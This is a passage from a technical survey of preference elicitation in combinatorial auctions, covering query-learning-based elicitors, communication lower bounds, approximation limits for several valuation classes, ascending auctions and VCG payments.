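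T must also be new to the learner. The manifest valuation contains only genuine bids, so it never overestimates a bundle's value, and its error on S must be an underestimate. If T had already been among those bids, the manifest valuation would have given S at least the value of T, which is the correct value of S.

Each counterexample therefore yields one new listed bundle. For t listed bundles, the algorithm makes at most t + 1 equivalence queries and tm membership queries, the same limits as for yes/no lists.

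Suppose two bidders each list 20 bundles drawn from 30 items. The conversion then produces at most 40 refusals before a round in which both accept. This requires at most 82 demand queries and 1,280 value queries, allowing two value queries to identify each counterexample and 30 to reduce it. Full revelation would require more than two billion values.

### An auction that ends early

The procedure can also stop before it has learned the valuations. Suppose the items are A, B and C. Bidder 1 wants only the complete set, ABC, and would pay 20 for it. Bidder 2's XOR bid lists A at 5, B at 4 and C at 3, so any bundle is worth as much to bidder 2 as the most valuable item in it. The optimal allocation gives everything to bidder 1.

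Both manifest valuations start at zero. In the first round, the elicitor prices every bundle at zero and suggests that each bidder take nothing. Both refuse. Bidder 1 names ABC, worth 20, and bidder 2 names A, worth 5. Bidder 1's learner then queries AB, AC and BC, which are worth nothing, so it adds ABC to its list at 20. Bidder 2's learner adds A at 5. These steps take five value queries.

The best allocation under these estimates gives ABC to bidder 1. The elicitor quotes bidder 1 a price of 10 for ABC and 0 for anything less, and quotes bidder 2 a flat price of 10 for every non-empty bundle. Bidder 1 would gain 10 from ABC, so it accepts. Bidder 2 would lose money on any purchase, so it prefers to buy nothing. The allocation brings in 10, and no other brings in more, because selling anything to bidder 2 leaves bidder 1 with a bundle priced at 0. The elicitor has proved the outcome optimal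 without learning what B or C is worth to bidder 2.

Suppose the elicitor instead sets bidder 2's prices equal to its manifest valuation, charging 5 for any bundle that contains A and nothing for the others. These prices also support the allocation under the current estimates, but B is now free, so bidder 2 asks for it, and its learner adds B with a value of 4. In the next round C is still free, so bidder 2 asks for C, and the learner adds it with a value of 3. Bidder 2 does not accept until the fourth round.

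| Prices for bidder 2 in later rounds | Rounds | Value queries | Demand queries | Bids learned from bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price of 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Its manifest valuation | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 of 3 |

The elicitor could also have stopped early by using bounds. If bidder 2 had named ABC in the first round instead of A, its answer of 5 would have shown, under free disposal, that it valued no bundle above 5. Together with bidder 1's four answers, this bound would have been enough to prove the outcome optimal without a second round. The conversion doesn't include this check, so adding it between rounds may save questions.

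### Which prices to quote

The prices in the second row of the table follow a formula that Lahaie and Parkes themselves give for keeping the price list short:

p_i(S) = max{0, ṽ_i(S) − π_i}.

Here π_i is a discount equal to what bidder i would gain from its allotted bundle. A bidder allotted nothing gets no discount, so its prices equal its manifest valuation. With XOR bids, the manifest valuation never exceeds the true valuation, so this bidder will refuse the allotment as long as the learner has missed anything that affects its valuation. An elicitor that uses the formula must therefore learn every losing bidder's valuation completely.

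In his doctoral thesis, *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation* (2007), Lahaie acknowledges this problem and notes that it gets worse with more bidders, since more of them lose. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) avoids a similar waste in a different task, finding a lottery over outcomes that everyone in a group will accept. Its algorithms use query learning to find the limits of what a person will accept, but in expectation they need to do this only for the few people who constrain the choice.

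Lahaie and Parkes left open which supporting prices would lead bidders to reveal the least. At one extreme, every price equals the manifest valuation, and the seller collects the whole apparent value of the allocation. At the other, bidders keep as much of that value as possible. They conjectured that bidders would reveal less as prices moved towards the second extreme, because the demand query would then be less like an equivalence query.

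In the three-item auction, however, the difference comes from the prices of bundles that bidder 2 isn't going to receive. The elicitor can raise these prices above the manifest valuation as long as selling the bundles would not bring in more than selling ABC to bidder 1. The division of value between seller and bidders doesn't explain the difference, because bidder 1 can pay 10 for ABC under either way of pricing bidder 2's bundles, which leaves the seller and the bidders with the same amounts.

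Lower prices for the winner can work against this aim. If bidder 1's price for ABC is 20, the elicitor can charge bidder 2 up to 20 for any bundle, and at that price bidder 2 will refuse every bundle even if it has undiscovered bids of 12 or 15. If bidder 1's price is 10, the elicitor will discover those bids, although they don't affect the outcome. But a lower price helps with bidder 1. Suppose bidder 1 would also pay 3 for AB, which is priced at 0. It would refuse ABC at 20, because it gains nothing at that price and would gain 3 from AB, but it would accept ABC at 10. The elicitor therefore has to divide a limited margin between the winner and the loser, and the best division depends on which of them has more undiscovered bids.

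High prices for losing bundles don't invalidate the result. The lemma holds for any prices that support the allocation under the manifest valuations, so a bidder's refusal still gives the learner a counterexample.

### Why bundle prices make a difference

The conversion is consistent with Blum and colleagues' result for the auction on a grid, where finding the row bidder's hidden set H takes exponentially many queries even though both XOR bids are short. It takes that many because their demand queries set a price for each item, which almost always makes H more expensive than the cheapest row.

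With prices for whole bundles, the elicitor can charge 1 for any bundle that contains a complete row and nothing for any other. Being satisfied is worth exactly 1 to the row bidder, so it gains nothing from buying a row. Unless H contains a complete row, which is extremely unlikely in a large grid, the bidder can get H for free, so it names a bundle that contains H. The elicitor then uses value queries to remove items one at a time until only H is left. For 900 items, this takes one demand query and at most 900 value queries, compared with an average of at least about 17 million queries when prices are per item.

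The price list in this query has only 30 entries, one for each row. The query amounts to asking the bidder whether it wants anything that isn't on the list. Blum and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that Lahaie and Parkes can elicit XOR bids efficiently because they use this more powerful kind of demand query.

In return, the bidder has to apply the elicitor's pricing rule to every bundle it considers, instead of simply adding up item prices.

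### What the theorems guarantee

Lahaie and Parkes's first theorem is that if a polynomial number of membership and equivalence queries is enough to learn each bidder's valuation exactly, then a polynomial number of value and demand queries is enough to find an optimal allocation. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of items and the total length of the bidders' valuations, each written in the language its learner uses.

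This doesn't rule out very long messages, since a demand query could contain a separate price for every bundle. The second theorem adds that if the learners run in polynomial time, total communication is polynomial. The proof relies on the discount formula, which lets the elicitor describe all of a bidder's prices by sending the manifest valuation and the single number π_i. A learner that runs in polynomial time can only write down a manifest valuation of polynomial length. The flat price in the three-item auction is shorter still, but Lahaie and Parkes give no general method for finding such prices.

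Neither theorem bounds the elicitor's computing time. In every round, the elicitor has to find the best allocation for the manifest valuations, which can be NP-hard. Lahaie and Parkes accept this because they regard communication as the more serious obstacle in practice, and existing programs solve many large allocation problems quickly.

The guarantees depend on the length of the valuations' descriptions because supporting prices can be as complex as the valuations. For unrestricted valuations, no procedure can guarantee communication polynomial in the number of items alone. Lahaie and Parkes instead guarantee little communication when the valuations have short descriptions, so their result depends heavily on the language chosen to describe valuations.

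A valuation can be written as a polynomial instead of an XOR bid, with a variable for each item that is 1 if the bundle contains it and 0 otherwise. For example, x_A + 2x_B − x_A x_B describes a bidder who values A at 1, B at 2 and the pair at 2. An additive valuation of thirty items takes thirty terms as a polynomial but 1,073,741,823 listed bundles as an XOR bid. The figures are reversed for a bidder who wants any single item and has no use for a second.

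Lahaie and Parkes take their learner for polynomials from Schapire and Sellie, and this learner doesn't require free disposal. For threshold valuations, where any r items from a certain set of k satisfy the bidder, they use Littlestone's Winnow2 algorithm, which needs r as an input but not the set of k items. The table gives the most queries each learner can need for one bidder, where t is the number of listed bundles or terms.

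| Valuation | Equivalence queries | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| XOR bid | t + 1 | tm |
| Polynomial | mt + 2 | (mt + 1)(t² + 3t)/2 |
| Any r of k items | 8r² + 5k + 14kr ln m + 1 | none |

Learning a polynomial with 20 terms over 20 items takes at most 402 equivalence queries and 92,230 membership queries. That is less than a tenth of the 1,048,575 values that full revelation requires, but still far too many for a person to answer. If a bidder wants any 10 of 20 particular items out of 100, Winnow2 needs at most 13,795 equivalence queries, while an XOR bid would have to list 184,756 bundles. Threshold valuations like this one always have short descriptions, so the guarantee for them is polynomial in the numbers of items and bidders alone.

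The elicitor can use different learners for different bidders in the same auction. It might use a polynomial learner for a bidder who values most bundles at close to the sum of their items' values, and an XOR learner for one who wants a few specific combinations. But it has to choose each learner before eliciting the bidder's valuation, and a poor choice can make the guarantee useless.

*More on the Power of Demand Queries in Combinatorial Auctions* (Lahaie, Constantin and Parkes, 2005) adds a learner for the OR bidding language, in which a bidder can win several listed bundles at once as long as they don't share items. The language suits complements well, but the learner has to quote prices in it too, so computing a bundle's price can be NP-hard. In his thesis, Lahaie therefore describes the algorithm as mainly of theoretical interest.

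### The comparison with one-shot bidding

A bidder could instead submit its whole valuation at the start, in a suitable language. This would also take only a polynomial amount of communication, and the auctioneer would ask only one question. Lahaie and Parkes concede this, but see two advantages in their procedure. The bidder doesn't have to translate its preferences into the auctioneer's language, and it reveals its whole valuation only in the worst case.

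The first advantage is real but limited. A bidder may be able to value bundles and compare offers without being able to write a formula for its preferences, and the learner can produce one. But an auctioneer could get the same help by running the learner before a one-shot auction. For XOR bids, this wouldn't require equivalence queries. The elicitor can set prices equal to the manifest valuation and ask the bidder whether it wants anything at those prices. Each such query will return a counterexample until the list is complete.

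The second advantage depends on how often the procedure stops early, which the theorems don't establish. They show that elicitation is no harder than learning with these queries, but not that it is easier. In his thesis, Lahaie measured how much the elicitor leaves unlearned. He ran the procedure on simulated auctions of 20 items until it stopped, then kept running the learners until they had learned every valuation.

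With polynomials, stopping early gave a moderate saving, avoiding between about 15% and 31% of the value queries needed to learn everything. The simulated bidders had a value for each item and an extra value for each pair within a group of complementary items. Learning everything took 17% more value queries than stopping early when the group contained only one item, so that values were additive, and 44% more when it contained nine.

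With XOR bids, there was no saving. Lahaie attributes this to the test generator, which produced many bidders with short lists, most of whom lost. That probably contributed, but his prices would have limited the saving anyway. He used discounted manifest valuations, which lead a losing bidder to reveal its entire XOR bid. A better test would use longer lists and price the losing bundles differently.

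The experiments also did not require exactly optimal allocations. Bidders could accept an offer slightly worse for them than the best available, and Lahaie set the tolerance so that allocations achieved 99% of the maximum total value on average. Each result is an average over ten runs.

Lahaie also compared prices equal to the manifest valuations with lower prices that left bidders as much of the value as possible. Under the lower prices, two to five bidders kept about 30% of the total value, instead of none. But with polynomials the elicitor needed many more rounds, because more bidders were satisfied with each offer and so gave no new information, even when the elicitor would need it later. The lower prices also took longer to compute. Lahaie thought the results for queries and running time favoured the higher prices, if anything, so they don't support the 2004 conjecture that bidders reveal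 less under lower prices.

The choice of language had a much larger effect. In another experiment, Lahaie gave each of three bidders an OR bid with 15 listed bundles, but had the learners use polynomials or XOR bids. Polynomials worked well when the listed bundles were small, because many of them could be combined and their values mostly added up. XOR bids worked well when the bundles were large and usually overlapped, but with very small bundles, one XOR run hadn't finished after 24 hours. Both languages did poorly on some auctions with medium-sized bundles.

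When the bidders' valuations had short XOR descriptions, the procedure performed almost the same as iBundle, an earlier ascending auction by Parkes that also sets separate bundle prices for each bidder. Lahaie explains that both discover the listed bundles in nearly the same order. The conversion is therefore useful in practice mainly because it allows bidding languages other than XOR.

The thesis also proposes setting prices without copying the manifest valuations. The elicitor starts with a price for each item and adds prices for particular bundles only when item prices can't support the allocation. This would help with privacy, since an auctioneer that publishes discounted manifest valuations to prove its result shows every bidder what it has learned about the others. Lahaie expected item prices to come close to supporting the allocation when there are many bidders, so that losing bidders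 would have to reveal less, but he left this for later experiments.

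## How much must be communicated in the worst case

Lahaie and Parkes could guarantee short elicitation only for valuations with short descriptions. For unrestricted valuations, Nisan and Segal proved that every procedure needs exponential communication in the worst case, whatever kinds of question it uses. Their proof starts from the fact that an elicitor who can prove an allocation optimal also knows prices that support it. If two auctions have no supporting prices in common, the bidders' answers in them must differ. Nisan and Segal therefore looked for a very large collection of auctions in which no two share supporting prices.

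### Auctions in which every allocation ties

They found them among the auctions where every allocation has the same total value. With two bidders, such an auction exists for every valuation v that bidder 1 might have. It gives bidder 2 the dual valuation

ṽ(S) = v(M) − v(M∖S),

which extends the yes/no dual used in learning to amounts of money. If bidder 1 gets S, bidder 2 gets M∖S, which it values at v(M) − v(S), so the total is always v(M). Bidder 1 from the two-item auction, for example, values AB at 8, A at 4 and B at 3. Its dual values AB at 8, A at 5 and B at 4, and all four allocations total 8.

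If all allocations have the same total value and the empty bundle is free, each price must equal the bidder's value for that bundle. Because the totals are equal, the seller's condition means that the bidders' combined gain can't be higher in the chosen allocation than in any other. The bidders' condition can then hold only if each bidder gains the same amount from every bundle, and that amount is 0 because the empty bundle is free. In the example, bidder 1's prices must be 8, 4 and 3, whereas in the original two-item auction each item's price could vary within a range.

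Two different tied auctions therefore never share supporting prices. Each valuation that bidder 1 could have gives one tied auction, so the answers must be detailed enough to distinguish all of those valuations. With m items, this takes at least 2^m − 1 numbers, as many as bidder 1's full report. The same bound holds with more bidders, because the others might want nothing. Computer scientists call such a collection of cases a fooling set.

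In principle, a bidder could pack many numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Nisan and Segal exclude this by requiring that a small error in a message cause only a small error in its meaning. For values with limited precision, they count bits instead. Asking questions over many rounds doesn't avoid the bound. Nisan and Segal (2002) point out in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* that the bound applies even to an all-knowing oracle that announces the relevant bundles at the start.

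With two bidders, the bound is essentially tight, because bidder 1 can report its whole valuation and bidder 2 can then work out the best division. With n bidders, all but one can report, which takes (n − 1)(2^m − 1) numbers. Nisan and Segal left the exact minimum for three or more bidders open. An elicitor limited to value queries can't use this method, because the last bidder has to choose the allocation. The method therefore doesn't contradict Hudson and Sandholm's finding that an opponent can force any deterministic policy to ask every value query.

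### Accepting less than the optimum

An auctioneer could sell all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder. With n bidders, this takes only n numbers and guarantees at least 1/n of the maximum total value, since no bidder's share of the best allocation can be worth more to them than the whole bundle is worth to the winner. Nisan and Segal asked how much communication it takes to guarantee a larger fraction.

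The proof for two bidders uses valuations in which every bundle is worth either 0 or 1. Each bidder values any bundle of more than half the items at 1 and any bundle of fewer than half at 0. Bundles of exactly half the items can take either value, in any pattern. The best total is either 1 or 2, and selling everything as one bundle always achieves 1. An elicitor who guarantees more than half the maximum must therefore find a total of 2 whenever one exists, which means solving the problem exactly. The duals of these valuations have the same form, so the fooling-set argument applies and shows that the bidders must communicate at least one bit for every bundle of half the items.

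| Items | Bits needed | Time to type them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 184,756 | 2 hours |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 67 days |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years |

The times follow Nisan and Segal's assumption of 200 keystrokes a minute and eight bits per keystroke. The bound is no obstacle with ten items, but it rules out any guarantee above 50% in a two-bidder auction of 40 items.

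For more bidders, Nisan and Segal use a large collection of ways to divide the items into n shares, chosen so that any two shares from different divisions overlap. Each bidder has a private list of these divisions and is satisfied by its own share in any of them. If one division is on every list, the elicitor can satisfy all n bidders. If no division is on more than one list, it can satisfy only one. To guarantee more than 1/n of the maximum, the elicitor has to tell these cases apart, which takes at least

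ln 2 · e^(m/(2n²)) / n² bits.

This formula gives a weak bound for small auctions. With three bidders, the bound is only 20 bits for 100 items, but about 10²³ bits for 1,000 items.

When there are many bidders, simple procedures can do better than selling everything together. In one procedure, which Nisan and Segal adapt from Lehmann and colleagues, each remaining bidder names the bundle with the highest ratio of value to the square root of its size. The bidder with the highest ratio gets its bundle and leaves, and the others choose again from what is left. This guarantees at least 1/√m of the maximum total value, where m is the number of items. With 100 items and 50 bidders, that is 10%, compared with 2% from selling everything together.

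An auctioneer might also settle for a good result on average. Nisan and Segal prove that for some probability distributions over valuations, obtaining more than 1/n of the expected maximum still takes an exponential number of bits on average. The bidders' valuations may be correlated in those distributions. For two bidders with independent valuations, they prove only that for some distributions, obtaining 99.5% of the expected maximum takes exponential communication. They constructed these distributions to be hard and don't claim they are realistic.

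### Substitutes, diminishing returns and identical items

Much better guarantees are possible if the elicitor knows that the valuations have a certain structure. A bidder has a gross substitutes valuation if raising the prices of some items never makes it drop an item whose price stays the same. A bidder that wants a left shoe only as part of a pair violates this condition, because a higher price for the right shoe can make it drop the left one too.

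If every bidder has a gross substitutes valuation, single-item prices can always support an optimal allocation, so m prices, one per item, are enough to verify it. Any procedure must communicate at least m numbers, because gross substitutes valuations include additive valuations, and each additive valuation is its own dual.

Ascending auctions can find such prices, but greater precision makes them slower. Nisan and Segal illustrate this with a single item worth between 1 and 2 to each bidder. If the price rises in steps of 0.001, five bidders may have to give 5,000 yes/no answers. Five sealed bids rounded to the same precision take only about 50 bits.

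For substitutes, Nisan and Segal get the faster kind of procedure from the linear programming duality that Parkes used. They search for item prices that minimise the sum of the prices and the bidders' largest gains. The elicitor proposes item prices and a target gain for each bidder, then asks each bidder whether any bundle would give it more than its target. If a bidder names one, its reply shows that the proposal is wrong and in which direction. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm, uses these replies to narrow down the solution in a number of rounds polynomial in the numbers of items, bidders and digits. Nisan and Segal concede in their 2002 draft that this protocol is "not very natural", but it shows that polynomial communication is enough.

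A slightly larger class makes exact optimality exponentially expensive. A valuation is submodular if the value an item adds never increases as the bundle grows. All gross substitutes valuations are submodular, but not the reverse. The dual of a submodular valuation is usually not submodular, so Nisan and Segal construct a special case in which:

- a bundle S of fewer than half the items is worth 2|S|/m, where |S| is its number of items;
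- a bundle of more than half the items is worth 1;
- a bundle of exactly half the items is worth between 1 − 1/m and 1.

They also fix the total value of one even split, so only an even split can be optimal. To find out which one, the elicitor needs almost as many numbers as there are bundles of half the items, or about 138 billion for 40 items. However, with m items, choosing the wrong even split loses at most 1/m of the maximum value, or 2.5% for 40 items, so in this construction only the last small part of the value requires so much communication.

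Nisan and Segal knew that, for submodular valuations, polynomial communication could guarantee 50% of the maximum total value. The elicitor goes through the items in order and gives each one to the bidder for whom it adds the most value. They couldn't determine whether polynomial communication could guarantee 90% or 99%. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(2e), or about 81.6%, takes exponential communication. For two bidders, the limit it proved is 17/18, or about 94.4%. The valuations in the proof contain exponentially many "peaks", bundles worth more than most others of the same size, and the elicitor has to discover whether the bidders' peaks fit together.

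When the m items are identical, each bidder cares only about how many it gets, so a full report takes m numbers. Finding the exact optimum also takes at least m numbers in the worst case, because the duals of these valuations have the same form. An approximate answer can take less communication, because bidders can round their values and report only the quantities at which the rounded value rises.

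Suppose five bidders want some of 1,023 identical items, and each values the whole stock at between 0.5 and 1. If they round their values to multiples of 0.05, each bidder has at most 20 increases to report, and each report takes 10 bits, so 1,000 bits in total are enough to guarantee 90% of the maximum. With about a million items, the total would only double, because the number of bits per report grows with log m, where m is the number of items. Halving the permitted loss would also double the total. Under any procedure, guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(4m) of the maximum takes at least m − 1 bits.

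### The best guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Two other classes of valuation were important in later work. A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. It is XOS if the bidder has several lists of item values and a bundle is worth its highest total on any list. Unlike these lists, XOR bids assign values to whole bundles.

The table gives the shares of the maximum total that polynomial communication can guarantee. It is based on summaries in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) and *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026). Each class includes the ones below it.

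| Valuations | Best known guarantee | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | proportional to 1/√m | proportional to 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| XOS | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Submodular | just over 63.2% | 81.6% |
| Gross substitutes | 100% | 100% |

The XOS figure, 1 − 1/e, is the limit as the number of bidders grows. With two XOS bidders, procedures can achieve 75%. Only the submodular case in the table has a substantial gap between what procedures achieve and what researchers have ruled out.

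The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) derive the 50% limit for subadditive bidders from an auction much like the one with overlapping shares. Adding 1 to the value of every non-empty bundle makes the valuations subadditive. The best total is then 2n when all the bidders can be satisfied and at most n + 1 when only one can, so the ratio is close to 2 when there are many bidders.

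Qiu and colleagues proved in 2025 that adding bidders with simple valuations can make the problem harder. A single-minded bidder wants one particular bundle and can report its whole valuation in a short message. Yet adding enough of these bidders to an auction with many XOS bidders reduces the best possible guarantee from 63.2% to 50%. With many subadditive bidders instead, the guarantee falls from 50% to 33.3%.

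Their XOS example arranges the items in a grid. Each XOS bidder wants items from its own row and has a long private list of small sets of columns that would suit it. Each single-minded bidder wants all of one column. If the same set of columns appears on every XOS bidder's list, the elicitor can satisfy almost everyone by giving those columns to the XOS bidders and the rest to the single-minded bidders. But finding that set takes exponential communication. If the elicitor gives the XOS bidders more columns to be safe, fewer remain for the single-minded bidders, so it can do little better than serve one group and get half the total value.

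With subadditive bidders, a simple procedure achieves the best possible guarantee. The elicitor finds the best allocation among the bidders with short valuations and an allocation worth at least half the maximum among the subadditive bidders, then chooses the better of the two. If the bidders with short valuations contribute a share x of the optimal total, the chosen allocation achieves at least the larger of x and (1 − x)/2 of that total, which is never less than 1/3.

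All these figures assume that bidders answer honestly. A deterministic procedure may guarantee much less if it must also make honesty each bidder's best strategy, however the others behave. Qiu proved that, even with gross substitutes, the share of the best possible total value that such a procedure can guarantee with polynomial communication shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

### Auctions in which prices only rise

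*On the computational power of demand queries* shows that a polynomial number of demand queries can approximate the optimum as well as any procedure with polynomial communication. Ascending auctions, which use demand queries at prices that can only rise, can do much worse unless they set separate bundle prices for each bidder. Blumrosen and Nisan proved this result about ascending auctions without limiting the number of queries, so it concerns which facts an auctioneer can learn, not how much the bidders must communicate.

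The problem with item prices arises in an auction of two items, A and B. Bidder 2 will pay 2 for either item or for both. Bidder 1 will pay 2 for the pair, α for A alone and β for B alone, where α and β are unknown and between 0 and 1. The optimal allocation gives bidder 1 whichever single item it values more and gives the other to bidder 2, so the auctioneer needs to compare α with β.

While both prices are below 1, bidder 1 asks for the pair, because adding the second item always increases the bidder's value by more than 1. To learn anything about β, the auctioneer must raise the price of A above 1. Bidder 1 will then never ask for A alone, and since the price can't come down, the auctioneer learns nothing about α. A separate price list for each bidder doesn't help.

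The loss here is small on average. If α and β are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the best auction reveals one of them and gives bidder 1 that item if its value is at least 1/2. The expected total is 2.625 instead of 2.667, a loss of about 1.6%. Blumrosen and Nisan expect the loss to grow with the number of items. Restarting from low prices doesn't solve the problem in the worst case, because the number of restarts needed can grow exponentially with the number of items.

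Bundle prices aren't sufficient either if every bidder sees the same ones. Blumrosen and Nisan's example has four items, and any bundle not listed is worth as much as the best listed bundle it contains:

| | Bundles worth 2 | Bundle of unknown value |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | AC, BD | CD, worth α |
| Bidder 2 | AB, CD | BD, worth β |

If α is larger than β, bidder 1 should get CD and bidder 2 should get AB. If β is larger, bidder 1 should get AC and bidder 2 should get BD. To learn about α, the auctioneer must raise the price of BD above 1 so that bidder 1 stops preferring it. But bidder 2 faces the same price and will then never ask for BD, so the auctioneer can't learn about β. Likewise, learning about β prevents the auctioneer from learning about α. With personalised bundle prices, the auctioneer could raise the price of BD for bidder 1 alone.

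Blumrosen and Nisan prove that two kinds of ascending auction can't guarantee more than the larger of 4/n and 4/√m of the maximum total value, where n is the number of bidders and m the number of items. The limit applies to auctions that price items individually, even if each bidder sees different prices, and to auctions that show every bidder the same prices, even if they price bundles. With 10,000 items and at least 100 bidders, the limit is 4%.

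These limits matter for real auctions. Since 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission has sold spectrum in simultaneous ascending auctions, which raise item prices until no two bidders want the same licence. Such auctions work well for substitutes, but Blumrosen and Nisan cite evidence that bidders in the US auctions placed extra value on neighbouring licences. They also prove that, for any group of substitutes bidders, adding a certain bidder would prevent every ascending item-price auction from reliably finding the optimum, unless the group's combined valuation is additive.

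### Why experiments can still show large savings

In Hudson and Sandholm's simulations with two bidders and ten items, the elicitor needed only 17% of the value queries required for full revelation. Nisan and Segal's bound requires at least 1,023 of the 2,046 numbers, or 50%, in the worst case. The two figures are compatible because the bound comes from auctions in which all 1,024 allocations tie. With randomly generated values, such a tie is extremely unlikely, and the elicitor can usually reject many allocations while knowing little about them.

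Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, give an example where the typical and worst cases are even further apart. Two bidders again have yes/no valuations, and the elicitor knows that each accepts more than half of the ways to split the items evenly, so at least one split satisfies both. To find one, the elicitor divides the splits into two parts and asks each bidder how many it accepts in each part. In at least one part, the two counts add up to more than the number of splits, so that part contains a split that both accept. The elicitor then repeats this within that part, and the whole search takes at most about 5,500 bits for 40 items. An elicitor limited to demand queries, even with bundle prices, may need about 69 billion bits.

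If each bidder accepts at least two-thirds of the even splits, a deterministic elicitor still needs about 46 billion demand queries in the worst case. But at least a third of the splits satisfy both bidders, so an elicitor that picks splits at random and asks both bidders about each one needs at most six value queries on average, whatever the valuations are. Random selection loses this advantage when good allocations are rare. Nisan and Segal describe a distribution in which each bidder accepts just over half the splits but only two splits satisfy both, and the average number of demand queries under that distribution is also exponential.

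Simulations of small auctions can't show which of these situations a large real auction would resemble. In 2006, Nisan and Segal observed that no simulation of elicitation had handled more than about a dozen items. They compared their result to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule satisfies certain reasonable conditions for all possible preferences. That theorem led researchers to study which rules work for particular kinds of preferences, and Nisan and Segal argued that auction designers should likewise specify the valuations for which their designs work. For example, Blum and colleagues' random divisions work when bidders want only small bundles.

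## Payments and truthful answers when preferences are partly revealed

A certificate proves an allocation optimal only if the answers in it are true, and bidders may have reason to lie. Suppose each winner in the two-item auction pays the value it reported for its bundle. Bidder 1 values A at 4, so it gains nothing if it tells the truth and pays 4. If it reports 3.5 instead, the split appears to be worth 9.5, which still beats the 9 from giving both items to bidder 2, so bidder 1 still gets A and gains 0.5. If winners paid nothing, every bidder would exaggerate. In both cases the elicitor maximises a total based on false values.

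VCG payments, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, remove this gain by charging each bidder the loss its presence causes the others. Let V_−i be the highest total that the other bidders could reach if bidder i were absent, and let (S_1, …, S_n) be the chosen allocation. Bidder i then pays

V_−i − Σ v_j(S_j), where the sum covers every bidder j other than i.

Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get both items, which it values at 9, instead of only B, which it values at 6. Bidder 1 therefore pays 3. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would get a value of 8 instead of 4, so bidder 2 pays 4. Bidder 1 gains 4 − 3 = 1 from the auction and bidder 2 gains 6 − 4 = 2.

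Truth is the best policy because bidder i's gain equals

v_i(S_i) + Σ v_j(S_j) − V_−i.

The first two terms add up to the total value of the allocation, and bidder i's answers cannot change the last term. The bidder therefore wants the elicitor to choose the allocation with the highest true total, which the elicitor will do if the answers are truthful. If bidder 1 says that A is worth 3.5, it still pays 3. If it says 2, it loses A. If it says that the pair is worth 12, it wins both items and pays 9, which is 1 more than they are worth to it.

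These payments depend on each bidder's value for the pair and for the item it receives. Those four values are among the five answers that proved the split optimal, so the elicitor doesn't need to ask anything more here.

### When payments take more questions than the outcome

The two demand queries at prices of 3.5 for A and 5 for B also proved the split optimal, but they don't determine the payments. Bidder 2's choice of B shows only that adding A would be worth at most 3.5 to it, so bidder 1's payment could be anything from 0 to 3.5. Likewise, bidder 2's payment could be anything from 0 to 5.

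Prices of 3 for A and 4 for B do determine the VCG payments, as long as bidders name every bundle that ties for best. At these prices, bidder 1 gains 1 from either A or the pair, and bidder 2 gains 2 from either B or the pair. These ties show that adding A is worth exactly 3 to bidder 2 and adding B is worth exactly 4 to bidder 1. The prices support the best allocation both when the two bidders are present and when either is absent. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) shows that every procedure that verifies VCG payments reveals prices with this property, and that such prices always determine the payments. This extends Nisan and Segal's result about outcomes to payments.

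Calculating the payments can require information that isn't needed to choose the outcome. In one of Lahaie and Parkes's examples, one bidder always values the only item at 1 and the other values it at some unknown amount below 1. The elicitor knows without asking anything that the first bidder should win, but that bidder's payment is the second bidder's value, which the elicitor still has to learn.

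An elicitor that works from bounds, like Hudson and Sandholm's, can find the payments by solving the allocation problem again with each winner removed in turn. It can skip the losers, who pay nothing because removing one of them leaves the best allocation unchanged. Lahaie and Parkes estimate that these reruns multiply the communication by roughly the number of bidders. The real increase may be smaller, since many earlier answers can be reused.

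By contrast, Conen and Sandholm proved that their best-first search yields the payments with no further value queries. By the time the search stops, it has valued every combination, feasible or not, with a higher total than the winning one. If the other bidders could do better without bidder i than they do in the chosen allocation, adding bidder i's chosen bundle to that better allocation gives a combination with a higher total than the winning one, so the search has already valued it. In the two-item auction, these combinations are A and the pair, worth 13, and the pair and B, worth 14.

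Computing the payments requires no further queries because the search already collects more values than it needs to determine the best outcome. The n-fold estimate applies to a procedure that stops as soon as it has proved which outcome is best.

In *An Iterative Generalized Vickrey Auction*, Parkes measured the extra information needed to compute payments by simulating an auction with rising prices. The first phase finds the allocation. In the second, the auctioneer simulates dummy bidders to keep some of the winners bidding until their bids reveal what the payments depend on. The auctioneer then gives each winner a discount on its bid. In runs that found the right allocation 95% of the time, bidders had revealed 77% of their value information after the first phase and 83% after the second. The first phase took 149 rounds on average, and the second took 18. The payments approached VCG payments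 as the price steps shrank, but Parkes proved this convergence only for special cases, such as when each bidder wants a single item.

### What truthfulness means when questions depend on answers

In a sealed-bid VCG auction, bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a bidder's best choice whatever the others do. Elicitation usually achieves only an ex post equilibrium, in which answering truthfully is best whatever the others' valuations are, provided that they answer truthfully too. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, point out that it is enough for each of the others to answer as a truthful bidder with some valuation would, even if that valuation isn't its own.

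Suppose the elicitor asks bidder 1 what a single item is worth, lets bidder 2 hear the answer, and then asks bidder 2. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's stated value. Bidder 1 values the item at 10. Bidder 2 plans to say 9 if bidder 1 says more than 5, and 0 otherwise. If bidder 1 tells the truth, it pays 9 and gains 1, but if it says 5, it pays nothing and gains 10. Telling the truth is therefore not a dominant strategy, but it is still an ex post equilibrium, because a truthful bidder 2 would not base its answer on bidder 1's.

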